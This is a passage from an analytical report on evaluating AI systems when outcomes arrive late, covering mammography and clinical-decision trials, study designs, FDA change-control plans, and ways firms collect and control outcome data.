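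These checks are practical for batteries. If lifetimes have a standard deviation of 100 cycles, detecting a 50-cycle shortfall takes about 31 cells per version. A hospital confirming a reduction in strokes and heart attacks from 10% to 8% would again need 6,400 patients and a year of follow-up, and by then the system's developers might have replaced it several times. A good proxy lets them make those changes without waiting each time, but they would still be relying on a year-old check.

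## Testing AI systems when outcomes arrive late

By the time a hospital learns how an AI system affected its patients, the developer may have replaced the system. General-purpose models change especially fast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index of model capabilities for about a year from March 2023, and that the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, using Epoch's figures, reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 15 times during a two-year follow-up.

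Hospitals don't have to switch whenever a better model is released, and specialised medical software changes more slowly than general-purpose AI models. Even so, the main result of the largest randomised trial of AI in breast screening came out after a newer version of the software was available.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's public screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

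The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which come to light between screenings, after a mammogram that had seemed clear. Earlier signals arrived first:

| Date | Event | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | First women join | | |
| December 2022 | Last women join | | |
| 2023 | Cancers found at screening, first 80,033 women | 6.1 per 1,000 | 5.1 per 1,000 |
| December 2024 | Transpara 2.1 becomes available | | |
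| 2025 | Cancers found at screening, all women | 6.4 per 1,000 | 5.0 per 1,000 |
| January 2026 | Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

The 2023 figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, and the interval-cancer rates come from HealthDay (2026). The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the later detection rates and reports that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

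MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a set margin of 20%. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial passed, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. By the formula used earlier for drug trials, confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 would take nearly 600,000 women per group.

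The early result also looked better than the later one. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those working without it (338 against 262), but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the remaining extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

The main result came almost five years after the first woman joined the trial. It applies to Transpara 1.7. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) confirms that the trial used this version.

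### A short trial with too few successes

A shorter test can still fail to give a clear answer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a set of tasks in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and half to use language models as well. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, about six months later.

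The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the main sequence of tasks, so about 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect the difference. But only 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed it with the internet alone, and 4 of 77 (5.2%) with the models. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the model group's rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

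At the internet group's completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An 80% chance would have required roughly 400 people per group, by the same formula as before. Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials. They also recorded partial progress, and the model group was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Partial progress is a more sensitive measure than completion, but the 22 results aren't independent, because someone who never starts a task fails every later step too.

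The models changed even during the eight-week trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, in the final week. The trial therefore tested access to whatever models the three chosen companies offered that summer, and its results can't separate one model's effect from another's.

### Clinicians' errors and patients' recovery in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal but can still ignore the advice.

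*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

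The patients' own reports were less clear. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Some other patient measures were misleading. Patients whom the doctors judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

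The error ratings have a weakness too, since the doctors could judge only what clinicians had written down, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. The drop in treatment errors was larger, at 19–22%, when language models rated the visits instead. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because AI Consult is itself a language model assessing the same notes. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyse and report it.

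A second trial followed almost immediately, led by researchers from outside Penda and OpenAI. It enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

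The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the AI tool than without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The adjustment reversed the direction because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the reduction in adjusted odds as a 23% decrease in treatment failures.

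Most patients in primary care recover even if their clinician makes a mistake, so treatment failures are rare even though errors are common. One of the researchers told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At the rate the trial enrolled patients, reaching that number would take more than three years. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a trial that included every visit could reach it in just over four months, but the clinics would have to find out what happened to each patient.

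### Delays after the last outcome

Waiting for outcomes accounts for only part of the time these studies took:

| Study | Follow-up per person | Last outcome due | Results public | Further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | About two years | December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 months |
| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Korom and colleagues | Eight days | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
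| Agweyu and colleagues | 14 days | July 2025 | Summer 2026 | At least 10 months |

Agweyu and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2025, and the journal accepted it in June 2026. The fastest study was released as a preprint, before journal review. A hospital that writes its analysis program before the outcomes arrive could use the results internally within days, but without the benefit of outside criticism. The time saved matters most when the follow-up is short.

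### What an old result says about a new version

The most direct evidence comes from running both versions of a system on old cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009–2018. The women's outcomes were already known, so the researchers didn't have to wait for them.

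| Examinations given the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| Cancers found at screening (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| Radiologists' false alarms (3,071) | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The new version was better at flagging cancers that radiologists had found, but no better at flagging the interval cancers they had missed. Both versions gave the top score to almost the same number of interval cancers, although 23 gained that score with the new version and 24 lost it.

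Larsen and colleagues think that version 2.1 might raise the detection rate above MASAI's. Their data give little reason to expect fewer interval cancers and can't show how radiologists would use the new scores. The archive also has no biopsy results for women whom only the software would have recalled, so it can't show how many additional cancers the software would find.

How people use a tool can matter as much as which version they use. In Penda's first month with AI Consult, treatment errors fell by 4%. They fell by 13% in the following weeks, after Penda had adjusted the model's instructions, made the tool faster and begun coaching clinicians. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, though the uncertainty ranges for the two estimates overlap.

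It helps to break the effect into steps:

failures avoided = errors avoided × failures avoided per error avoided

The first Penda study implies about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, and the second estimates about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Taken at face value, these results mean one failure is avoided for every 14 errors avoided. At that rate, a new model that avoided 100 errors per 1,000 visits would avoid about seven failures. This ratio depends mainly on patients and diseases, so it could stay the same when the model changes, but only if the new model prevents errors of similar importance. The ratio is also very uncertain, because the second study's result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more. This is the same reasoning as for a surrogate index, and it fails in the same ways.

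An old result is reasonable evidence about a new version if:

- the task, the patients and the point at which staff see the advice haven't changed;
- the new version does at least as well on stored cases with known outcomes, including the kinds of case where mistakes do most harm;
- staff receive a similar number of alerts and act on a similar share of them;
- someone has examined the cases where the two versions disagree.

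Findings of no benefit and no harm are harder to apply to newer models. A weak result for GPT-4o doesn't show that a stronger model would fail, and a clean safety record doesn't rule out new kinds of mistakes in its successor. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" for this reason. The control groups' results stay useful for longer because they don't depend on the model. Anyone planning another trial at Penda can now expect treatment to fail for about 2% of patients.

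### Designs for a system that keeps changing

Researchers have to wait two years for a two-year outcome, but they can choose a study design that allows for new versions of the AI system in the meantime. The entries for speed and cost are rough judgements.

| Design | Speed | Cost | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside human decisions | Days for agreement with staff, full delay for outcomes | Low | How accurate the system is on today's cases | Nobody acts on the advice, so its effect is unknown |
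| Staged roll-out | Weeks to months, plus the delay | Low to moderate | Whether having the tool changes outcomes | Groups can influence each other, and the tool may change midway |
| Standing trial | Slow to set up, then faster for each version | High at first | Whether one version is better than another or than none | Each version may get too few patients |
| Monitoring after release | Continuous, with the full delay | Low per patient | Whether serious problems are appearing | Other changes can look like effects of the tool |

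Penda ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who didn't have access to it. The tool checked their notes and stored its alerts without showing them. This let Penda compare how often clinicians with and without the tool left a serious concern unresolved. A developer could also use this method to run several new versions on the same visits at once. But hiding alerts raises an ethical problem. In the group with hidden alerts, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult had raised several red alerts. Anyone planning a silent test needs to decide beforehand which warnings staff must see.

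Silent running also leaves some outcomes missing, because nobody investigates a patient whom only the software flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that dealt with this problem. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design is not purely silent, but it can reveal cancers that both radiologists missed.

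In a staged roll-out, every clinic eventually gets the tool, in random order. A clinic network that plans to install an update everywhere can test it in the same way, at little extra cost, by giving it to a random half of its clinics a month early. A network with as many visits as Penda would have about 17,000 in each group. Even if it learned every outcome, this would be somewhat too few to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to about 1.6%, because patients at the same clinic tend to be similar. Most updates would probably have a smaller effect than that.

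A standing trial keeps its hospitals, staff and control group in place while researchers add new versions of an AI system and drop old ones, much as the HEALEY trial does with drugs. This avoids repeating the set-up, but each version still needs enough patients. A trial that enrols 1,000 patients a month gets about 1,600 in seven weeks, or 800 in each of two groups. Detecting a fall in strokes and heart attacks from 10% to 8% takes 3,200 patients per group, so each version would have to stay in the trial for more than six months.

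The alternative is to test a policy, such as always using the developer's current version, against ordinary care. The trial then pools the results from all the versions, as Hong and colleagues' trial did with its models. This measures whether keeping up with the developer's releases helped patients on average, but one harmful version could go unnoticed among several good ones. Recording which version handled each case lets researchers look for a harmful one later.

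Monitoring after release is the best way to find rare harms. If a tool causes no serious harm to *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. In the second Penda trial, no serious harm was attributed to the tool among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group, so the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,560. Studies of ordinary practice can include far more people. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, for example, examined AI within Germany's screening programme. But without random assignment, a change in the patients or the clinics' equipment could explain an apparent effect.

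### What American regulators allow

The FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get some updates approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them, and the FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan can still require a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

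For example, a maker of mammogram software might plan to retrain it on images from more types of X-ray machine. It could promise to release the new version only if it flags at least as many known cancers as the old one on a fixed set of stored cases, without many more false alarms. This test takes days, whereas a plan that required two years of follow-up to count cancers diagnosed between screenings for every update would save paperwork but little time.

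The procedure is therefore most useful for changes that manufacturers can test well on stored cases. Replacing the underlying model is harder to plan for. Penda designed AI Consult so that Penda could replace GPT-4o with another model, including one built later. An American manufacturer wanting the same freedom would have to persuade the FDA that its tests could catch a future model's mistakes, or submit a new application when that model arrived.

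## Ways for firms to collect outcomes at scale

A company that can't find enough outcome data in old records has five main ways to collect more. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Route | Investment | Speed | Type of data | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an automated laboratory | Millions to hundreds of millions of dollars | Slow to build, then days to weeks per round | Results of chosen experiments, including failures | The measurements don't predict what customers need |
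| Buy an operating business | Its purchase price, mostly recoverable if it keeps its value | Months to buy, longer to join the records | Decisions and results from ordinary work, and the right to run trials | The business loses value, or its records are poor |
| Record results from a deployed product | Low per result once the product exists | From launch, plus the feedback delay | Outcomes of the system's own actions | Mistakes harm users, and many results go missing |
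| Pay a data supplier | A price per dataset or task | Weeks to months | Mostly demonstrations and expert judgements | The supplier delivers what is easy to produce |
| Join a shared programme | Low for each member | Often years | Standardised measurements | Rivals get the same data |

### Automated laboratories

Leash Biosciences, a company in Salt Lake City, runs a laboratory to produce training data for AI. It claims to have tested 6.3 million molecules of its own design against nearly 1,000 proteins and collected more than 44 billion measurements (Pennic, 2026, *Leash Biosciences Raises $11M to Expand Automated Lab for AI Drug Discovery*).

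According to its profile on the start-up database FounderLodge, the company uses DNA-encoded libraries, in which every molecule carries a DNA tag that identifies it. Staff mix the library with one protein, wash away the molecules that don't stick, and read the tags on those that remain. They can therefore test millions of molecules at once in a single tube.

Pairing 6.3 million molecules with 1,000 proteins gives at most 6.3 billion combinations, so 44 billion measurements would be about seven per combination. Many are presumably repeats and controls. Leash raised $9.3 million in a 2024 funding round. If that money had paid for all 44 billion measurements, each would have cost about a fiftieth of a cent.

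Other laboratories produce far fewer results, mainly because each result takes more work. All of these are the companies' own figures:

| Company | Output | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Leash | 44 billion measurements in total | Whether a molecule sticks to a protein |
| Ginkgo, with OpenAI | Almost 150,000 data points in six months | How much protein a mixture makes |
| Radical AI | More than 25 alloys a day | An alloy that the laboratory has made and examined |

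Radical AI would need 11 years to make 100,000 alloys at 25 a day. But an alloy's measured strength is close to what a customer wants to know, while a molecule that binds to a protein is still far from being a drug. Leash plans to spend part of its latest $11 million on experiments other than binding, according to *ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

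Several better-funded companies are also building laboratories. Periodic Labs, founded by former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers, started in 2025 with $300 million and works on new materials such as superconductors. Lila Sciences has raised more than $500 million for what it calls "AI science factories". Medra, which raised $52 million in late 2025, makes robots that operate ordinary laboratory instruments. These sums reflect investors' expectations and don't measure how many usable results the laboratories produce.

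### Measuring once and practising many times

In October 2026 Leash launched Minos, a set of virtual research environments. An AI agent chooses an experiment, gets a result based on measurements Leash has already made, and decides what to try next. Pennic reports that agents ran about 100,000 campaigns, each a series of these experiments, in the first six weeks, or roughly 2,400 a day.

Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, explain how this kind of replay works in a set of tests based on published experiments. One test uses the Suzuki reaction, which chemists use to join two molecules:

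1. The agent receives instructions and a few results to start from.
2. It orders a batch of 48 reactions from a catalogue of 2,764 that chemists have already run.
3. A program looks up the recorded results and returns them at once.
4. The agent studies them and orders another batch, up to four in all. The 192 reactions it can order are about 7% of the catalogue.
5. The agent then writes a program that predicts the results of 1,844 other reactions, which it could not order.

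To pass, the agent has to find enough good reactions and rank unseen reactions well. The best of ten agents passed 72% of its trials across six such tests, but the agents failed the hardest test in 25 of 30 attempts.

If an agent ran the Suzuki test 100 times, it would receive 19,200 results from only 2,764 measurements made by chemists. The repetition would give it no new facts about chemistry. It could still learn how to search, such as when to abandon an approach, because it can make different choices in each run and see the results.

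Leash reports that leading models were poor at this, persisting with unproductive experiments and failing to change strategy when results contradicted their assumptions. The company plans to publish results showing that models improve substantially after training in Minos, but until then Minos is better established as a test than as a training method.

Replay can't teach an agent about experiments that nobody has run. In OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein project, GPT-5 suggested extra ingredients, and staff bought some of them for the third round. An agent training on records of the first two rounds could have requested the same ingredients, but the records would have contained no results for them. An agent trained only on such records might learn to stop requesting new ingredients.

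A developer can fill these gaps with a model that estimates the missing results, as Wen and Liu do in one of their six tests. The agent then learns partly from simulated results and can pick up the model's errors. In their tests, the agent also can't order the same experiment twice, so it can't practise deciding when a surprising result needs a repeat.

Another weakness of published results is that the agent may already know where to look. In a test on magnetic alloys, choosing the compositions closest to one recommended in the literature would have found 39 of the best 60. Wen and Liu changed the scoring so that agents also had to search elsewhere. Leash's private measurements reduce this problem, though less so for the environments it has released publicly.

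A large collection of measurements also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn general rules from it. In 2024 Leash used its own data to hold a public contest to predict which molecules would stick to three proteins. Endpoints News' *AI underwhelms in Leash Bio's binding contest* reported that nobody did well and that the models seemed to be memorising more than reasoning. Today's models might do better, but finding out would require testing them on new kinds of molecules.

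Laboratory records can also preserve scientists' decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 points at which a real laboratory had to choose its next experiment. It gave AI agents the records available at the time and scored their choices against 20–22 criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. However, the laboratory's decision is demonstration data, so an agent that proposed a better experiment could get a low score, and nobody would know the experiment was better without running it.

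AI developers can instead work with partners that have measurements to analyse. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which agents searched data from millions of brain cells. The agents produced a list of promising leads, which scientists still have to test in new experiments.

### Buying businesses

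A company that owns a factory can use the factory's records without persuading another firm to share them. More importantly, it can change the factory's settings to learn what happens.

The purchase price overstates the cost of the data, because the buyer can sell the business later. Suppose a developer buys a factory for $50 million and sells it for $45 million after three years, and trials and lost production cost $1 million a year. If the factory otherwise breaks even, the data cost $8 million, or $2 per result if the developer tests four million parts. If the factory lost half its value, each result would cost $7.

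The largest reported plan of this kind involves Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he was co-leading Project Prometheus, a company with $6.2 billion to develop AI for engineering and manufacturing. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise $100 billion for a fund that would buy manufacturers and use AI to automate them. It's reasonable to infer that the factories would also provide training data, but reports of talks aren't evidence that anyone has bought a factory for its data.

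AI developers have also formed ventures with investment firms. In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys accounting and IT services companies, and agreed to place staff in them. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to bring its Claude models into mid-sized businesses. The stated aim in both cases was to use AI to improve how businesses work. Staff inside these companies can see where models fail, which is valuable to developers even if they don't train on customer records.

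Firms can collect data by running a business. *Data-Driven Automation*, a theoretical paper, models data as a by-product of economic activity, so whoever does more of the work collects more of the data. The model doesn't show that the data would be worth the cost of running a business the owner doesn't otherwise want.

### Learning from deployed products

A developer whose product is already in use can collect outcomes without buying a business. The system acts, someone records what happened, and the developer trains the next version on the records. That version then acts in the same setting and produces new records.

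Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, described such a loop in 2025 for robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes:

1. A robot attempts the task, and a person can take over to correct a mistake.
2. Someone records whether the attempt succeeded.
3. A second model learns from these records to estimate, at each moment, how far the robot is from finishing.
4. The training program marks actions that brought the robot closer to success than expected.
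5. The robot's model trains on both good and bad actions, with the marks attached. When the robot next works, it asks for actions of the good kind.

The company reports that this more than doubled the number completed per hour for some of the hardest tasks and at least halved the failure rate. The tasks take minutes and have visible outcomes. Step 3 also helps with credit assignment, because the robot doesn't have to treat every movement in a failed attempt as a mistake.

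Self-driving vehicles collect outcomes continuously, but the most important ones are rare. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. American roads have about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have one or two fatal accidents over that distance on average. Even if Waymo's cars had caused no deaths, the rule for rare harms given earlier would only show that their true rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the American average. Near misses and hard braking occur often enough for a developer to learn from within days, but they are proxies for serious accidents.

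Besides collecting records, firms may have to pay people to label them. Bot Auto, which makes self-driving trucks, spent $212,552 on human labeling of training data before its first trip without anyone in the cab, according to an executive's article in Fast Company, *The industrial revolution now reshaping AI* (2026). This is a small sum for such a project, but it excludes the trucks, engineers and computing. The labels also aren't outcome data, since a box drawn around a pedestrian marks what is in the picture but not whether the truck responded safely.

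The loop works less well for a product that only gives advice. A doctor, for example, can ignore the advice, and the patient may never report back. The developer therefore has to record what the user did as well as what the system recommended, and pay for follow-up where normal use of the product doesn't reveal the result.

### Paying data suppliers

Buying data from suppliers is the quickest way to start, but much of what they sell isn't outcome data. In *The world needs an AI lab — for Data*, Samuels also argues that records of real work are better than data people produce on set tasks, and adds that these records are usually private, scattered and not ready for training. He is chief executive of Protege, which sells access to such records, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

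More usefully, he points out that a developer's purchasing department may order "medical conversations" without knowing what the researchers want to teach the model. A supplier could fill that order with thousands of conversations and no record of how any patient fared. To get outcome data, the developer would need to ask for the decision, the outcome, the date of each, and the number of cases the supplier lost track of.

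Samuels also proposes standard quality scores for datasets, like the credit scores that lenders use. These would help buyers compare suppliers, but a dataset could be accurate and still useless for a particular decision. For example, the hospital's data on ten million prescriptions might get an excellent accuracy score despite including no follow-up visits.

He supports his case with datasets that preceded advances in AI. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the modern wave of AI, took three years to assemble and had 3.2 million images in its first version. The people labelling the pictures could do so by looking at them. Three years of similar effort would produce far fewer results for a treatment that takes two years to assess.

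### Shared and public programmes

Companies can also share the cost of measurements that none of them would pay for alone. The Protein Data Bank shows how valuable this can be, but it took decades to build. Governments are now trying to create scientific datasets for AI.

The British government announced OpenBind in June 2025 with £8 million of funding. The project measures how drug-like molecules attach to proteins at Diamond Light Source, a national X-ray facility in Oxfordshire, and aims to produce 20 times as much of this data as the world collected in the previous 50 years. If each structure cost $100,000, the RCSB's estimate for replacing one, £8 million would pay for only about 110. The project therefore depends on a much cheaper process, in which robots test many molecules on crystals of the same protein, and on a facility the public has already paid for.

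The American programme, the Genesis Mission, is broader. The executive order that established it in November 2025 directed the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, government scientific data and robotic laboratories in one platform for AI research. The order gave the department 240 days to review its automated laboratories and 270 days to demonstrate an initial version of the platform on at least one scientific problem. The department can link existing datasets that quickly, but new laboratories, such as its planned 97-robot laboratory, take longer.

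Public data are less attractive to a company that wants an advantage over its rivals. They are most useful for measurements that everyone needs and for results, such as failed experiments, that companies have little reason to publish.

### A Stargate for data

In his essay *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, proposes combining many of these routes in one very large programme. He estimates that AI developers already pay suppliers about $7 billion a year for data, and expects total spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. Spending would have to almost double every year from 2026 to reach that level.

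DePue calls the internet a one-time subsidy to AI. He estimates that it contains only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text, and thinks developers are also running out of difficult tasks for reinforcement learning. Much of the remaining knowledge is in private records or people's heads. He argues that the last pieces of this knowledge could be worth a great deal, because a system that can do 99% of a job still needs a person to do the rest.

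His programme would start with a census of existing data. Its planners would predict what models will still do badly in 2030 and work backwards to decide what to collect now. He suggests:

- licensing private datasets, or buying the companies that own them;
- running some companies at a loss for the sake of their data;
- persuading important companies to stop deleting records, even before anyone has agreed to buy them;
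- collecting more data through consumer products;
- changing the law on data from publicly funded research.

DePue leaves the full plan for a later essay, so these ideas don't have individual cost estimates. DePue explicitly gives data collection as a reason for owning companies, which the reports on Prometheus and the developers' ventures don't.

Firms may not need so much data if AI systems can learn from as few examples as people do, as Forethought expects. Forethought argues that AI could discover the better learning methods itself, and that these methods would carry over to new fields even though trained models often don't. For instance, the algorithm that mastered chess could also learn Go. Developers could then gather enough data for most jobs in a few months, using records as messy as the experience people learn from.

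DePue answers this kind of argument by saying that progress on learning methods is slow and hard to predict, while the present methods already work. He also says that no method can learn from information nobody has recorded. Forethought's prediction depends on a breakthrough that hasn't happened, so it is a weak reason to stop collecting data now, though a better one for not buying millions of examples of every job, most of which would lose their value if the breakthrough came.

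Commercial interests could also limit how much outcome data developers can collect. As data become more valuable, their owners gain bargaining power, and a company may not want to sell its expertise to a developer that could resell it to competitors. Some may accept only contracts under which the developer keeps none of their data. A model that learned on the job could still improve inside a customer's own systems without sending records back to the developer. This would benefit the customer, but it would not improve the developer's other models.

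DePue claims that, given the same amount of data, today's models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming. This is also unproven. Much of the data he proposes to collect would record how people work, not the results of their work, and a larger budget wouldn't speed up slow outcomes or reveal ones that nobody observes.

### A budget for 100,000 outcomes

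Suppose a company has about $1.2 million to collect 100,000 usable outcomes. It could test molecules in a laboratory or follow up patients at clinics that already use its AI tool.

In the laboratory, it would test aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that stick to a chosen target. A Google project described in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) gives a cost of $1–$3 per candidate, with about 1,000 candidates per round and one to two weeks per round. The budget uses the middle of each range and makes these further assumptions:

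- One candidate gives one outcome, and 10% of the results are unusable.
- The company runs four series of rounds side by side.
- Equipment and space cost $300,000.

For the clinics, the budget borrows the number of visits and the follow-up time from Penda Health in Kenya, and rounds its response rate up to 40%. It assumes:

- The clinics have 400,000 visits a year, all using the tool, and staff call each patient eight days after the visit.
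- Calls cost $1.50 per patient, including repeated attempts.
- The clinics receive $1 per visit for their records.
- The clinics already pay for the tool, and the company needs no new equipment.

Each route needs four people, at $150,000 a year per person including overheads, and takes 13 weeks to set up. These figures exclude the costs of training a model and obtaining ethical approval.

| | Laboratory | Clinics |
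|---|---|---|
| Cases needed | 112,000 candidates | 250,000 visits |
| Direct cost per case | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Total direct cost | $224,000 | $625,000 |
| Equipment and space | $300,000 | None |
| Time, including set-up | 55 weeks | 47 weeks |
| Staff | $635,000 | $542,000 |
| Total | $1.16 million | $1.17 million |
| Cost per usable outcome | About $11.50 | About $11.70 |

In the laboratory, the candidates account for less than a fifth of the total cost. The total falls to about $890,000 with the lowest price and shortest rounds in the Google project's ranges, and rises to $1.43 million with the highest price and longest rounds.

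The two collections cost almost the same but would provide different information. The laboratory gets 28 successive rounds in each series, so a model can choose new candidates 27 times based on earlier results. The model learns only about how candidates stick to the chosen targets.

The clinics' data concern people's health, but only about 4,000 of the 100,000 patients who answered would report that they weren't feeling better. According to the formula used for drug trials, if the company gave the tool to a random half of the patients, it could detect a fall in that share from 4% to about 3.65%. The test would be less sensitive in practice because patients at the same clinic tend to be similar, and the 150,000 patients who didn't answer might have fared differently from those who did.

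The clinics' low price also depends on the eight-day follow-up. If the company called patients after a year and kept the same staff, the project would take 98 weeks and cost about $1.76 million, even if just as many patients answered.

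## Who controls the data

One organisation often holds the record of an action while another holds the record of its result. To train on this data, a developer needs both records and permission to use them.

### Who holds each part

In the blood pressure case, six parties hold part of the record:

| Party | What it holds | Can it link the drug to the stroke? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her symptoms, whether she took the drug, where she had treatment | Yes, but only for herself |
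| Doctor | Her reasons for the choice, often unwritten | For patients who come back |
| Hospital, as employer | Prescriptions, test results and later visits | Yes, unless another hospital treated the stroke |
| Maker of the blood pressure monitor | Readings from many hospitals | No, it doesn't know the prescription |
| Supplier of the records software | Copies of many hospitals' records | Often, but only if its contracts allow it |
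| AI developer | The question and the model's recommendation | Only if somebody sends back the prescription and the result |

The hospital is usually best placed to join the two halves of the data, but it may not be able to retrieve its own records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that suppliers of image-storage systems often charge hospitals high fees per image to retrieve their own scans, and that many hospitals delete or overwrite old data to save space. An insurer has records of strokes treated anywhere, because it pays for the treatment, but its claims records contain less medical detail.

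A chip manufacturer knows its factory settings and test results, and the company that makes its machines may have logs from many factories. If a chip fails in a car three years later, the carmaker has that result. There is no single legal or economic answer to whether a car's owner or its manufacturer controls the data the car generates, according to a column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. John Deere and General Motors have insisted that they own the software in their vehicles and, by extension, control its data.

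### Four predictions

People disagree about who will end up with most of the outcome data:

| Holder | Best argument | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | A product with more users collects more data, improves and attracts more users | Business contracts usually bar training, and results arrive after the conversation has ended |
| Established firms | They see both action and result, and the records give them an advantage over rivals | Each firm sees only its own cases, so it learns slowly |
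| Intermediaries | They can join records from many holders and check them once for all buyers | Owners can withdraw, and buyers struggle to judge the data |
| Public bodies | They can require everyone to contribute and let everyone use the results | They are slow, and firms won't volunteer their most valuable records |

For now, established firms and hospitals hold most real-world outcome data. S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) describes businesses as racing to keep their proprietary data out of model training. AI developers do best where their product records the result, as when a coding assistant runs a program. Intermediaries that succeed can lose their independence. For example, Flatiron Health built a business on cancer patients' records, and the drug company Roche bought it in 2018 for $1.8 billion, according to the Communications of the ACM column.

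### What the law permits

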